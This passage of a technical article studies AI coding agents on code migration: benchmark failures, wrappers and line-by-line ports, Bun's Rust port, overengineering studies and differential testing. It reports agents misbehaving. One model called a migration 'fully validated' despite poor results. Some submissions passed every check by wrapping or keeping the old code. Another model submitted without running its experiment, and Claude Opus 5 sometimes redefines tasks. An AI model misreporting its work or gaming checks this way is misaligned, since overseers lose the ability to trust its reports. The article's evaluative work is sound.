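| No termination | The program had no rule for stopping and hit the time limit |

In the first phase, 27% of failures were wrong or incomplete experiments (the top three rows), 47% were faults in the migrated code (the bottom three), and the rest were rejections by the judges. The agent would normally have found a crash or an endless run by running its own program to the end on a clean machine. A fidelity gap is closer to a missed detail, because the migration lost something from the original and the only sign is a disappointing result at the end of a long run.

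Claude Opus 5 ran each experiment to the end before submitting and spent an average of 8.7 hours on each project. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged one hour per project, submitted nanochat without a full run, and passed fewer projects.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 11.1 hours per project and GLM-5.3-Flash 12.6, yet both passed fewer projects than Sol, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. Running the experiment also helps only if the agent takes the result into account. Muse Spark 1.3 ran the full experiment for a project called LoRA, got a score far below the original paper's, and described its migration as "fully validated".

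Cai and colleagues conclude that checking separates successful migrations from failed ones. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but it comes from reading the records of seven different models, and Opus 5 may be better at migration as well as more careful. A fairer test would hold the model fixed and change only how it checks its work. The T2J-Bench harness that made the agent compare its code with the running original came close to this, and it raised the same model's score by about 7%. Careful comparison seems to help, but by less than the contrast between Opus 5 and Sol suggests.

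Running the main experiment also tests only the code that experiment uses. The two largest projects that agents migrated successfully in XStack, x-transformers and HSTU, shrank to a fraction of their original size. Both are libraries with many options, and the new versions kept the parts needed to train and evaluate the main model but dropped some options that other researchers might rely on. Both still passed because XStack grades the experiment's result.

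## Old code left in place, wrapped or copied line by line

Some agents preserved the old behaviour by keeping the old code, whereas the agents that changed Conduit's web addresses or blanked PyCryptodome's description had replaced the old stack. In SWE Refactor Bench, 180 of 520 submissions failed the audit, including 30 that passed every fixed check.

Those 30 are a quarter of the submissions with perfect test results, and they came from seven of the eight models. On four tasks, including cmark and httpbin, the audit rejected every submission that passed every check. The human reviewers who judged six of the tasks saw 15 of the 30 submissions and accepted only two as genuine migrations.

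OpenAI's models left migrations incomplete much more often at low effort settings. GPT-5.6 Luna failed the audit on 15 of 20 tasks at low effort and 3 of 20 at maximum effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11 failures to 5. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on five to eight tasks at every setting, so more reasoning doesn't always help.

### Three ways to keep the old code

Suppose an agent has to move a C library to Rust. Its main function, `to_html`, turns Markdown into a web page by parsing the text and then rendering the result. The sketches below simplify three kinds of submission that Hong and colleagues describe.

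The crudest is the original code, returned unchanged. The agent may have done nothing, or it may have copied the C into a file with a Rust name. The C compiler will still accept that file if the build script tells it to ignore the name:

```
cc -x c -c to_html.rs
```

Every test passes, because this is the same program as before.

The second is a thin wrapper, a new function that only calls the old one:

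```rust
extern "C" { fn old_to_html(text: *const c_char) -> *mut c_char; }

#[no_mangle]
pub extern "C" fn to_html(text: *const c_char) -> *mut c_char {
    unsafe { old_to_html(text) }
}
```

The first line declares a C function called `old_to_html`. The rest defines a Rust function that passes its input to the C function and returns the result. In a framework migration, the equivalent would be a Starlette application that passes every request to the old Flask one.

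The third is a half-finished rewrite:

```rust
pub fn to_html(text: &str) -> String {
    let document = parse(text);       // rewritten in Rust
    unsafe { old_render(document) }   // still the C function
}
```

This version passes the tests if the agent translated `parse` correctly. Part of the migration is done, but developers still have to compile and maintain the C code until someone replaces the last call to it.

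A wrapper leaves the team worse off than the original code did, because it leaves a requirement unmet and adds unneeded code. If the team wanted to get rid of C's memory bugs, it still has all of them, plus a Rust layer that does nothing useful. Adding an option to `to_html` now means changing code in both languages, and anyone tracing a bug has to follow it from one to the other.

Some wrappers are necessary, though. GitHub's gradual migration needed code to connect the TypeScript and Rust parts of its program. Bun's Rust code still calls C and C++ libraries such as JavaScriptCore, which the rewrite was not meant to replace. Migration instructions therefore need to specify which old code to remove and, if the work is gradual, by when.

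### The rejected cmark ports

The cmark task shows how hard it can be to define a finished migration. Agents had 30 hours to rewrite the library's 41 C source files in Rust. Five of the 26 submissions passed all 4,184 fixed checks, but the audit rejected all five.

None of the five was a wrapper. Each met seven of the eight audit criteria, including those requiring that the build compile no C and link no ready-made copy of the old library. All five failed the eighth, which requires that Rust really be the implementation, because they followed the C statement by statement and still managed memory by hand. The audit's verdict on one of them, by Claude Opus 5, was that "this is the original transliterated into unsafe Rust".

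A small example shows what such a port loses. This C code removes the title from a document:

```c
free(node->title);
node->title = NULL;
```

Forgetting the first line causes a leak, and forgetting the second can cause a double free. A line-by-line port keeps both risks:

```rust
unsafe {
    free((*node).title);
    (*node).title = null_mut();
}
```

A Rust programmer starting afresh would declare the title as an optional piece of text that belongs to the document, and would write only this:

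```rust
node.title = None;
```

Rust then frees the old title automatically, so neither mistake is possible. Hong and colleagues argue that this safety is the reason for moving cmark to Rust, so a port without it fails to achieve its purpose. No behavioural test could detect the problem, because the three versions behave identically.

Their definition of a migration doesn't fully support the rejections. A line-by-line port to Rust meets the migration condition, because the library builds from Rust and the C is gone. Safety is an additional requirement, which is fair to enforce only if the instructions included it. The person who reviewed the cmark submissions also rejected at least four of the five, but used the same criteria. This agreement shows that the model applied the rule as a person would, but not whether the rule is right.

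The cmark results also give some support to line-by-line ports. Six submissions passed the audit, but all six failed at least one fixed check, while five of the 20 that the audit rejected passed every check. The six that passed the audit may have lost some of the old behaviour in the redesign. The numbers are too small to be sure, since six submissions that each had a one-in-four chance of passing every check would all fail 18% of the time.

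### Why Bun chose a line-by-line port

Sumner chose the kind of port that the benchmark rejects. He considered it the least risky way to get to a release, because it changed as little behaviour as possible. He planned to make the code safer and more like ordinary Rust after releasing version 1.4.

He also wanted his team to recognise the code. In his example, a function that decides whether two names in a program can coexist, the Zig and Rust versions have the same structure and even the same comments, so anyone who understood the old one can maintain the new one. The resemblance also let a reviewer put the two files side by side and look for differences. If the agents had redesigned the program while translating it, somebody would have had to work out whether each difference was a mistake or an improvement.

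Bun's port was less literal than the rejected cmark ports seem to have been. Its agents had the table of lifetimes to follow, and the porting guide, which Gergely quotes, said not to use raw pointers (memory addresses that the compiler doesn't check) just to silence compiler errors.

The port did make the code somewhat safer before any redesign. According to Sumner, Rust's automatic clean-up fixed several memory leaks in error-handling code. It also made a larger repair practical. In the last Zig version, each run of Bun's build function leaked about 3 megabytes, so a program that ran it 2,000 times ended up using 6,745 megabytes. With the Rust version, the same program uses 609 megabytes. The developers had tried that repair in Zig but never merged it, partly because they couldn't be confident that it freed every piece of memory exactly once.

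Prisma, which put the Rust version into production on its hosting service, had a similar experience. It reports that the compiler found real problems even in code far from normal Rust, and that the new codebase was easier to contribute to. But it also says the unsafe code needs auditing and the unidiomatic parts need reworking in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

The main argument against such a port is that it keeps the old design, including its faults. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), Zig's creator wrote that the main problem with Bun was its code quality. He isn't a neutral judge, since Bun had just abandoned his language. But if he is right, a faithful translation will have carried much of the problem into Rust. The port also didn't fully preserve Bun's behaviour. Most of the 19 regressions came from lines that looked like the original but behaved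 differently.

I would put it down to what happens after the port.

Nobody will improve a benchmark submission after the agent stops, so a cmark port that manages memory manually will keep doing so. Bun's team, however, intends to keep working on the code. For a team like that, with a strong test suite, a line-by-line port is the better first step because it separates the risk of changing the language from the risk of changing the design. Stopping there is a poor choice if the aim was safety, but there is little pressure to continue once every test passes.

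### Bun's unsafe code since the port

Counting uses of the keyword `unsafe` in Bun's code is one way to check whether the second step is happening. An AI-generated audit from Bun (2026) found 13,365 uses on 21 May, a week after the merge. It traced two-thirds of them to three causes: performance, habits carried over from Zig, and calls to code in other languages. It proposed converting about 9,300 to safe code and leaving about 4,000, though many of its underlying figures are estimates.

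By 8 July the count was about 13,000, according to Sumner. The unsafe blocks covered about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, and 78% of them were one line long. The count had fallen by about 3% in seven weeks, but because the July figure is rounded, the true change could be close to zero.

The July count can't show whether the team kept its promise, because it comes from before the main refactoring was due to start. Sumner had put that work off until after version 1.4, which came out on 20 August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026).

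The count is also only a rough measure of safety. A mistake in one unsafe line can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so a small share of unsafe lines doesn't guarantee a small risk. A team could lower the count without making anything safer, by merging several blocks into one or wrapping them in a function presented as safe. The port did at least make the risky lines searchable, because it marks them with `unsafe`, a keyword Zig doesn't have.

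Bun's audit guards against this by counting a use of `unsafe` as fixed only if safe code can no longer cause memory errors there in the release build. Wrappers that hide the problem and checks that run only in debug builds don't qualify. The first of the plan's eight steps corrects functions that are marked as safe but aren't, which doesn't lower the number of `unsafe` uses.

### Completion requirements that somebody can check

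"Migrate this library to Rust" leaves room for all the submissions described above. The cmark criteria are more useful because each one rules out a particular shortcut:

| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No C source files remain, and the build compiles no C | Old code under a new name, and half-finished rewrites |
| The build links no ready-made copy of the old library | C code hidden in a compiled file |
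| Rust is the implementation | Wrappers and, as the audit applied it, line-by-line ports |
| The tested version is the one the build produces by default | A new version that exists only as an option |

A script can check a list of banned dependencies. For a move from Flask to Starlette, it would search for Flask in the application's code and in the full list of packages the build installs, since another package could install Flask as a dependency. The same kind of list can also block unwanted new dependencies. The cmark task banned all outside Rust libraries, and Bun's porting guide had a similar list. A script can't enforce the guide's rule about raw pointers, because the rule depends on why the agent used one.

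Inspecting the build catches old code that a text search misses. Hong and colleagues discard everything the agent compiled and rebuild from the source, so a leftover compiled file can't make an incomplete migration work. A team migrating away from Flask can also run the final build and tests on a machine without Flask, so that any code that still needs it fails. Removing the C compiler is harder in a move from C to Rust, because Rust's tools often use it for the last step of a build. The team would have to check the build log for C files instead.

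Some requirements can only be checked by reading the code, and these checks work best as narrow questions that require evidence. When the audit fails a submission, it has to cite something that another person can check. For Opus 5's cmark port, it cited line 55 of `src/inlines.rs` and the lines around it.

If safety is part of the purpose, it needs its own requirement. "No unsafe code" would be impossible for cmark, because C programs still have to call the library and they pass it raw pointers. A workable version might be:

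```
Unsafe code appears only in the files that exchange data with C.
All other code leaves the freeing of memory to Rust.
For each exception, give the file, the line and the reason.
```

A team that prefers to port first and redesign later can use the same text with a date attached.

One reading by a model isn't enough for borderline cases. The audit's three answers to each question agreed on 96.3% of 3,536 questions, but 35 of the 340 submissions that passed had at least one question on which one of the three answers was a fail. It makes sense to have a human review the split answers, since there were only 131 of them across all 520 submissions.

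## Overengineering: how much unneeded code agents write

A wrapper around an old library is unneeded code that only a migration can produce. Agents also write unneeded code when they fix bugs or add features, and nearly all the measurements come from those tasks.

The most common evidence is the size of agents' changes. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) compared successful bug fixes by 28 AI systems with developers' fixes for the same SWE-bench Verified issues. All 28 systems changed more lines on average than the developers, and the median system changed 2.22 times as many. A later Microsoft study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), ran 18 models on the same benchmark using Microsoft's GitHub Copilot CLI as the harness. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers.

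### Why the size of a change misleads

Most of the extra lines are tests. In the Microsoft study, 60% of the lines that agents changed were in test files. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes, so the comparison includes the agents' tests but not the developers'. Outside test files, the median model changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. Without documentation and comments, it changed 0.86 times as many.

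Leftover files explain the most extreme figures. One system in Luo and colleagues' comparison changed about 150 times as many lines as the developers did. In 320 of its 341 successful fixes, it also edited tests or left behind scripts for reproducing the bug. Those files are a nuisance, but they don't make the program itself more complicated.

Averaging ratios can also exaggerate the difference. For each fix, Luo and colleagues divided the agent's line count by the developer's, then averaged the results. Suppose a developer fixes one bug in 2 lines and another in 100, and an agent uses 10 and 80. The agent writes fewer lines in total (90 against 102), but its average ratio is 2.9 because it used five times as many lines on the smaller fix.

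### Reverting one block at a time

Goel and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a change the task required. Their method has four steps:

1. Replay the run. The researchers apply the agent's recorded edits to the original code one at a time and note which step wrote each line. They discard the roughly 3% of runs whose replay doesn't reproduce the submitted code exactly.
2. Split the change into blocks. A block is a group of neighbouring changed lines in one file. A new file counts as a single block.
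3. Revert one block to its original state and leave the rest of the change in place.
4. Rerun the task's tests. If a test now fails, the block is needed. If every test passes, it is unneeded. The researchers then restore the block and repeat the last two steps with the next one.

Necessity precision is the share of blocks that turn out to be needed:

$$NP = \frac{\text{needed blocks}}{\text{all blocks}}$$

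The main results use only blocks of non-test code. The benchmark replaces the agent's test files with its own before grading, so reverting an agent's test could not affect the outcome.

Suppose an agent adds a date filter to a shop's list of orders, in ten blocks of code:

| Block | What it does | Tests after reverting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Read the dates and filter the orders | Fail |
| 7 | Adds a factory class whose only job is to create the filter | Fail, because block 6 uses the class |
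| 8 | Checks for a missing date, which cannot occur | Pass |
| 9 | Writes a message to a log that nobody reads | Pass |
| 10 | Accepts an older date format that some customers still use | Pass |

Seven of the ten blocks were judged necessary, so the necessity precision is 0.7. But two of the ten verdicts are wrong. The factory in block 7 was judged necessary because the program crashes without it, but it is unneeded, and the crash happens only because other code calls it. Block 10 was judged unnecessary because no test covers it, but customers rely on what it does.

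Because of cases like block 10, Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the real excess. They also acknowledge that reverting blocks one at a time can mislead. But the share isn't a true upper limit, because of cases like block 7. The method is most likely to miss needless abstractions, because other code usually calls them.

### How much code the tests don't need

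On average, 11% of the code blocks in each of 6,728 successful agent fixes were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' fixes (an average necessity precision of 0.887 versus 0.864). Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

The amount of unneeded code depends more on the model than these averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

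Fixes with only one block of code raise the averages because they always score 1, and half of the developers' fixes were this small. Among fixes with at least two blocks, developers averaged 0.73 and agents about 0.75, so on average roughly a quarter of the blocks in a fix were unneeded for both groups.

Unneeded blocks of code changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases, for example by raising an error on an input the tests didn't include. Reviewers therefore can't skip this code as harmless. The researchers measured the effect by having GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code, then running the scripts on the agent's version with and without each block.

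They also ran the scripts on the developer's version. For 36% of the unneeded blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full version, which suggests that the block was useful and the tests had missed it. For 45%, it behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had made a change that the developer hadn't. For another 8%, the results were mixed or matched neither version, and the remaining 11% had no visible effect.

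Goel and colleagues then tried a stricter check for unneeded blocks, in which a block also counted as needed if the developer's fix changed the program's behaviour in the same way. The agents' average rose to 0.925, but the developers' rose to 0.970, which reversed the original result. No model beat the developers, and 12 of the 18 were significantly worse.

That check favours developers, because any change in behaviour a developer makes will match their own fix. If every block that changes behaviour counts as needed, agents again score slightly higher, at 0.978 to 0.970. The study therefore leaves open whether agents write more unneeded code than people do. It does show that tests alone are a poor way to identify unneeded code, since 33% of all the developers' code blocks counted as unneeded under the tests and only 3% under the stricter check.

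On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that mostly involve building new features, 58% of the extra edits (test edits plus unneeded blocks) were code. On SWE-bench Verified, 21% were code, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation. Agents and developers had nearly the same necessity precision on DeepSWE, 0.797 and 0.785.

Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, with a correlation of −0.59 between success rate and necessity precision. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 68% of the tasks with a necessity precision of 0.767, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50% with a precision of 0.866. Kimi K3 was among the exceptions, solving 66% with a precision of 0.822. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was close to zero.

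It's unclear why stronger models left more code that appears unneeded. They may overengineer larger tasks, or they may handle more real situations than the tests cover. The behaviour scripts could have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers ran them only on SWE-bench Verified.

### What the extra code does

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them. They also looked at why agents' fixes are longer than developers'. They first removed tests, new files and anything not written in Python, then had two AI models label the successful fixes that were still longer than the developer's. A fix could have several labels.

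| Label | Share of the longer fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | About 60% | A loop where a built-in function would do |
| Scope creep | 50–65% | Reformatting code unrelated to the bug |
| Overly defensive | 20–30% | Handling an error that the developer's fix assumes won't occur |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% | A comment that explains an obvious line |
| Overengineered | About 10% | A new class or option that the fix doesn't need |

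The last label covers only needless structure, but overengineering also includes unrequested features and pointless checks. The 10% figure may be too low even for structure, because removing new files also removes any factory or helper that an agent put in a new file.

The other percentages may be too high. The labelling models were instructed to assume that the developer's fix was minimal and optimal, and to give at least one label, so they could not label the extra code as useful, which it sometimes was in the Microsoft study.

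Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by creating the bugs themselves. They put one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest fix was to undo them. In one case that meant changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to convert data types. Both fixes passed the same five tests.

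They measured the excess as

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where $C$ is the function with the error, $G$ is the known fix and $M$ is the model's version. The distance $d$ is the number of code symbols and words that differ, divided by the length of the longer version. The leading models averaged 0.195, so they changed roughly an extra fifth of the function. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of fixes, and in 95% of the pairs where they had a majority preference, the fix with the lower $E$ was the one they found easier to review.

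Of the 530 largest rewrites, which came from five models, 64% included broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the whole problem again when a small repair would have been enough, and 24% added features such as charts. The 35% that changed what the function returned or its side effects are the most worrying for a migration, because they add unneeded code and can also lose behaviour.

Models also rewrote functions they could easily repair. They repaired 87% of errors in selecting part of a list, the highest rate for any kind of error, but these errors led to the largest rewrites. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such an error can look like a sign of missing checks elsewhere. The request may also have contributed, because it ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" could encourage a model to add code.

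### Smaller changes that are harder to maintain

In Chen, Xu and colleagues' *SWE-CI* (2026), all 20 models tended to change fewer lines than human developers had on the tasks the models solved. The researchers took 100 pairs of versions of real Python projects, on average 233 days apart, and gave agents up to 20 rounds to develop the earlier version until it passed the later version's tests.

But by one measure, their code was also harder to maintain. All 20 models scored lower than the developers on the maintainability index, a formula that takes into account factors such as how many branches the code has. Fifteen of them scored higher than the developers on Pylint, which checks surface conventions such as names and line length. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers had used their extra lines to structure the code better. That's plausible, but the study didn't test which of the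 developers' changes improved the score.

The setup helps explain why the agents changed so little. They were told to make only necessary changes and not to "over-develop", and they weren't allowed to edit tests. The human total also includes every change the developers made between the two versions, even those no test required.

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because each compares agents with a different baseline. Agents look worst when compared with the smallest possible fix to a ten-line function, because almost any other change counts as excess. They look best when they are told to do only what is necessary and their code is compared with months of human development. On ordinary bug fixes, agents write many more lines than developers, but most of those lines are tests and documentation.

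One real conflict remains. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that agents' code was consistently longer than developers', even without tests, while the Microsoft study found it slightly shorter. The first study counted characters, including comments, and averaged the length ratios of individual fixes, which gives tiny fixes a lot of weight. The Microsoft study compared total lines of code. The two also used different harnesses and mostly different models.

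### What Anthropic says about its own models

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. The guide covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 but says this only about Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Newer models can still go beyond the task. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5 can add steps nobody requested or decide for itself what the task should be. For narrow tasks, Anthropic recommends explicitly telling the model to do the work "at the scope intended". If the model sees a better approach, it should mention the approach in a sentence and carry on with the original request.

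These pages show that Anthropic considers the problem common enough to warn its customers, but they contain no figures on how often it occurs. The Microsoft study included Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, but not 4.5 or 4.6. Judged by the tests alone, all three included models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did on SWE-bench Verified.

In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports that it also removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model) for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced a rule to write no comments by default with an instruction to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

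Anthropic doesn't report how the cut affected the amount of unneeded code. The new rule is also ambiguous in a migration, because the surrounding code at first belongs to the old stack. An agent that followed it while moving a C library to Rust might write Rust that looks like C. Bun's developers would have accepted such code, but it would not have met the standard used in the audit of the cmark ports.

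The Opus 5 page also advises removing instructions to verify the work, because the model already checks its work unprompted and extra instructions waste effort. This is risky for a migration, given how much lost behaviour the separate verifying agents found in SWE Refactor Bench.

### Remedies compared

Researchers have tried to reduce unneeded code before, during and after the agent's work. The first and last rows below come from tests on single functions, and the others come from SWE-bench Verified.

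| Remedy | Effect on the excess | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a small edit at the start | $E$ fell from 0.195 to 0.131 | 2.3 percentage points more repairs passed |
| Ask a model to shorten the finished fix | Extra lines fell from 242% to 18% | Each system solved 29–44 fewer tasks |
| Ask the model to audit its own change | Removed 36% of unneeded blocks | 1.8% of fixes broke |
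| Revert every block that the available tests don't need | Removed 67% of unneeded blocks | 11% of fixes broke |
| Train a separate model to shorten fixes | Extra lines fell from 242% to 4% | Each system solved between 4 fewer and 24 more tasks |
| Train the model itself to make small edits | $E$ was 0.050, against 0.189 when training rewarded only correctness | 78% of repairs passed, against 74% |

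For the request in the first row, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the instruction, and $E$ fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings that they tested. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, $E$ fell from 0.299, among the highest values, to 0.159.

It isn't clear that asking an agent to keep its changes small works on a whole codebase. Among the 28 systems that Luo and colleagues examined, those with explicit instructions to do so changed 209% more lines than developers, and those without such instructions changed 191% more. But these were different systems, and some may have been given the instructions because they wrote too much. The line counts also include tests. This is much weaker evidence than Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which changed only the prompt. Goel and colleagues planned a similar experiment on full codebases but didn't run it.

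Asking a model to shorten a finished fix is riskier. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten fixes by four systems, giving it the issue and the relevant code. The systems had solved between 254 and 359 of the 500 tasks. The fixes became much shorter, but each system lost at least 29 of its solved tasks because the model had removed code that the fix needed.

In the self-audit, each model (or a closely related one) had to justify every block of its change and drop any it couldn't justify. The stricter check confirmed that 66% of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the audit left almost two-thirds of the unneeded code in place.

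Test-based pruning has the opposite problem: it removes too much. A program reverts each block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. This removed most of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. The researchers could also use it on only 2,495 of 6,724 fixes, mainly because many agents had left no tests that could be run separately.

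Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix and another 11% while revising that fix. Only 4% came from steps in which the agent was exploring the problem or testing an idea, so better clean-up after debugging would remove little of it. Stopping an agent as soon as its own tests passed raised necessity precision only from 0.700 to 0.710, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

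Training gave the best results, but they depended on the training method. Luo and colleagues first trained a fairly small model on pairs of long and short fixes. It learned to cut too much, and the average number of tasks solved by the four systems fell from 325 with their original fixes to 276. A second stage of training, which contrasted good short fixes with the model's own attempts, raised the average to 332. Even then, the model broke 19 to 28 working fixes per system. These losses aren't visible in the table because the model also repaired 23 to 43 failing fixes.

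Zhu and colleagues trained a small model (4 billion parameters) with reinforcement learning. A repair that passed the tests received a reward of $0.1 - E$, and one that failed received −0.2. A working repair with an $E$ above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a broken one. The model learned to make smaller edits and kept its general coding ability. When they instead trained it to imitate the known fixes, it repaired 93% of the kinds of error it had seen in training but only 46% of new kinds. Nobody has shown that either result holds for the leading models.

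### What may carry over to migrations

These studies measured bug fixes, new features and maintenance on an existing stack. None tested a migration, so their percentages can't predict how much of a migrated codebase will be unneeded.

These habits probably carry over to migration. A model that adds needless checks when writing a ten-line function is likely to add them when translating one, where they can do more harm. If the old system accepted orders without a postcode, a new check that rejects them is both unneeded code and a missed detail.

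The Microsoft study's method would need changes before it could measure unneeded code in a migration. In a port from Zig to Rust, reverting one block would remove its Rust code, and the program usually wouldn't compile without it. Almost every block would then count as needed, even if the port was bloated. A fairer test would simplify or delete parts of the new code while keeping the rest of the port working.

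Tests are also a weaker guide to which code is needed when changes are large. Goel and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with bigger changes, only about half of the code in developers' fixes was needed to pass the tests. A low necessity precision in a migration could therefore mean that the tests are poor rather than that the code is unneeded.

In a migration, rewarding small edits or telling an agent to keep as much of the original code as possible could backfire badly, because either would encourage the agent to leave the old code in place or put a thin wrapper around it. A safer instruction would be to keep the original's structure and behaviour, replace the old stack completely, and add only what has a counterpart in the old system or what the new stack requires.

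Pruning with ordinary tests is dangerous too, because it would delete code that only users depend on, such as the library's `SortedJSONResponse`. It is much safer if the tests also compare the raw output of the old and new systems. It seems better to start with the self-audit, in which the agent would list and justify every class, option and check that has no counterpart in the old code, and a person would decide what to delete.

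## Automated checks that find what the tests miss

The most direct way to check the preservation condition is differential testing, which means giving the old and new systems the same inputs and comparing what they do.

Most tests need somebody to work out the right answer in advance. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains how differential testing avoids this by comparing two programs that should behave identically. If their behavior differs, at least one has a bug. In a migration, the new version is the one to suspect, unless the team decides it prefers the change.

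### From a recording to a comparison

A basic comparison has five steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as web requests, commands or data files.
2. Run the old system on them and save what it does, including its output, its errors and the files it writes.
3. Run the old system again and compare it with its own recording. Anything that differs is noise, and the comparison needs a rule for it.
4. Run the new system on the same inputs, starting from the same data.
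5. Apply the rules to both sets of results and investigate every difference that remains.

The team also has to decide what counts as a difference. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) counts three cases: only one version raises an error, both raise errors of different types, or neither raises an error but their outputs differ. Under this definition, two errors of the same type match even if their messages differ. That is too lenient for a framework migration, because the form of error messages is one of the details agents tend to lose.

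Suppose that a library's old system produces a daily report on overdue books, and an agent has migrated it. For the same three members, the two versions print this:

```
old {"made":"2026-12-01T02:00:04Z","late":["Ana","Ben","Zoë"],"total":0.6000000000000001,"rate":"0.10"}
new {"made":"2026-12-01T02:00:09Z","late":["Zoë","Ana","Ben"],"total":0.6,"rate":"0.1"}
```

All four values differ, but only two of the differences matter:

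| Value | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `made` | Replace any time in the old format with the word TIME | Same |
| `late` | Keep the order, because the old system gives the same order on every run | Different |
| `total` | Allow a tiny numerical difference | Same |
| `rate` | Compare the text exactly | Different |

The rule for times should match only the old format, so that a report dated "1 December" still shows up as a difference. Even then, the rule would hide a time zone mistake. Setting both systems' clocks to the same moment avoids that problem by making the rule unnecessary.

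A difference in order is noise only if the old system's order varies between runs. When a database query returns rows in no fixed order, the comparison can sort both lists. If the order stays the same over many runs, somebody may rely on it.

The totals differ because computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit. The usual remedy is a tolerance:

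$$|x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}| \le \max(a,\; r\,|x_{\text{old}}|)$$

Here $r$ is the allowed error as a share of the old value, and $a$ is a fixed allowance for values close to zero. With $r = 10^{-9}$, the two totals count as equal. The team should choose $r$ and $a$ before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to raise them until everything passes.

The rate looks like a number but is text. A comparison that applied the tolerance to anything that looked numeric would miss the lost zero. A letter that used to quote a fine of 0.10 a day would then quote 0.1. Any rule for ignoring noise can hide a missed detail, so it's safer to apply each rule only to the fields that need it.

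### Thousands of generated inputs

A recording covers only the inputs that somebody collected. Fuzzing adds more by having a program generate large numbers of varied inputs automatically.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used differential fuzzing to check refactoring, which is restructuring code without changing what it does. They asked six models to simplify or speed up 364 short Python programs and functions, and to return the code unchanged if they couldn't do so safely. A fuzzer then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 inputs for each complete program and 2,000 for each function. If any output differed, the model had changed the code's behaviour.

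Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the rewrites that ran properly changed the program's behaviour. The programs' existing tests missed 202 of these 933 faulty rewrites, or about 22%. If all the sound rewrites passed their tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed every test were faulty.

The number of tests made little difference. Tests missed slightly more of the faulty rewrites in the set of programs, which averaged 21 tests each, than in the set of functions, which had three each. This may be because the extra tests exercised the same paths through the code, though the programs were also more complicated.

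GPT-4o, now an older model, had the lowest fault rate of the six, so we can't infer much about current agents from these rates. The finding about tests should stay relevant longer because it depends mainly on how much the tests cover.

Fuzzing can miss differences too. If a difference affects a share $p$ of possible inputs, the probability that $n$ random inputs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. With 2,000 inputs, that probability is 14% for a difference that affects one input in 1,000 and 82% for one that affects one in 10,000.

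Users may often send inputs that a fuzzer rarely generates. ChartMuseum's migrated upload code, for example, fails only when a particular header has a space before the semicolon. A fuzzer not designed for web headers would hardly ever produce such a header, but a customer's script might send one with every upload.

Only a mathematical proof could rule out differences on untested inputs. Hong and colleagues point out that the established proof methods need a way to relate the meanings of the two programs, which they say is missing when a whole codebase is rewritten in another language.

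### Aiming tests at the changed code

Random inputs can also miss the code that changed. Hu and colleagues built DiffTestGen, which uses a language model to write tests for the changed code. The tool starts from a pull request to a Python project and traces which public functions lead to the changed lines. It gives the model this information along with the change, then runs the model's tests on both versions of the code. It marks any changed lines that the tests haven't reached and prompts the model for more tests, until they reach every changed line or stop making progress.

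DiffTestGen removes noise by stripping out details such as timestamps, running every test again on both versions, and discarding any test whose result changes between runs. It found a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four projects. On average, each pull request took about 16 minutes and cost about four cents.

Information about how to reach the changed code helped more than extra tests. On 439 of the pull requests, DiffTestGen found differences in 350, while an earlier tool using the same model found them in 251. When the earlier tool generated more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen, its count rose to 277. Adding only the information about which functions to call raised it from 251 to 330.

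Most of these differences were probably intentional, since developers usually change code to change what it does. To look for accidental ones, the researchers took 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference. They had a model compare a sample of the differences with the developers' descriptions. The model flagged seven pull requests, five of which contained real regressions. Developers had already found and fixed two of the five.

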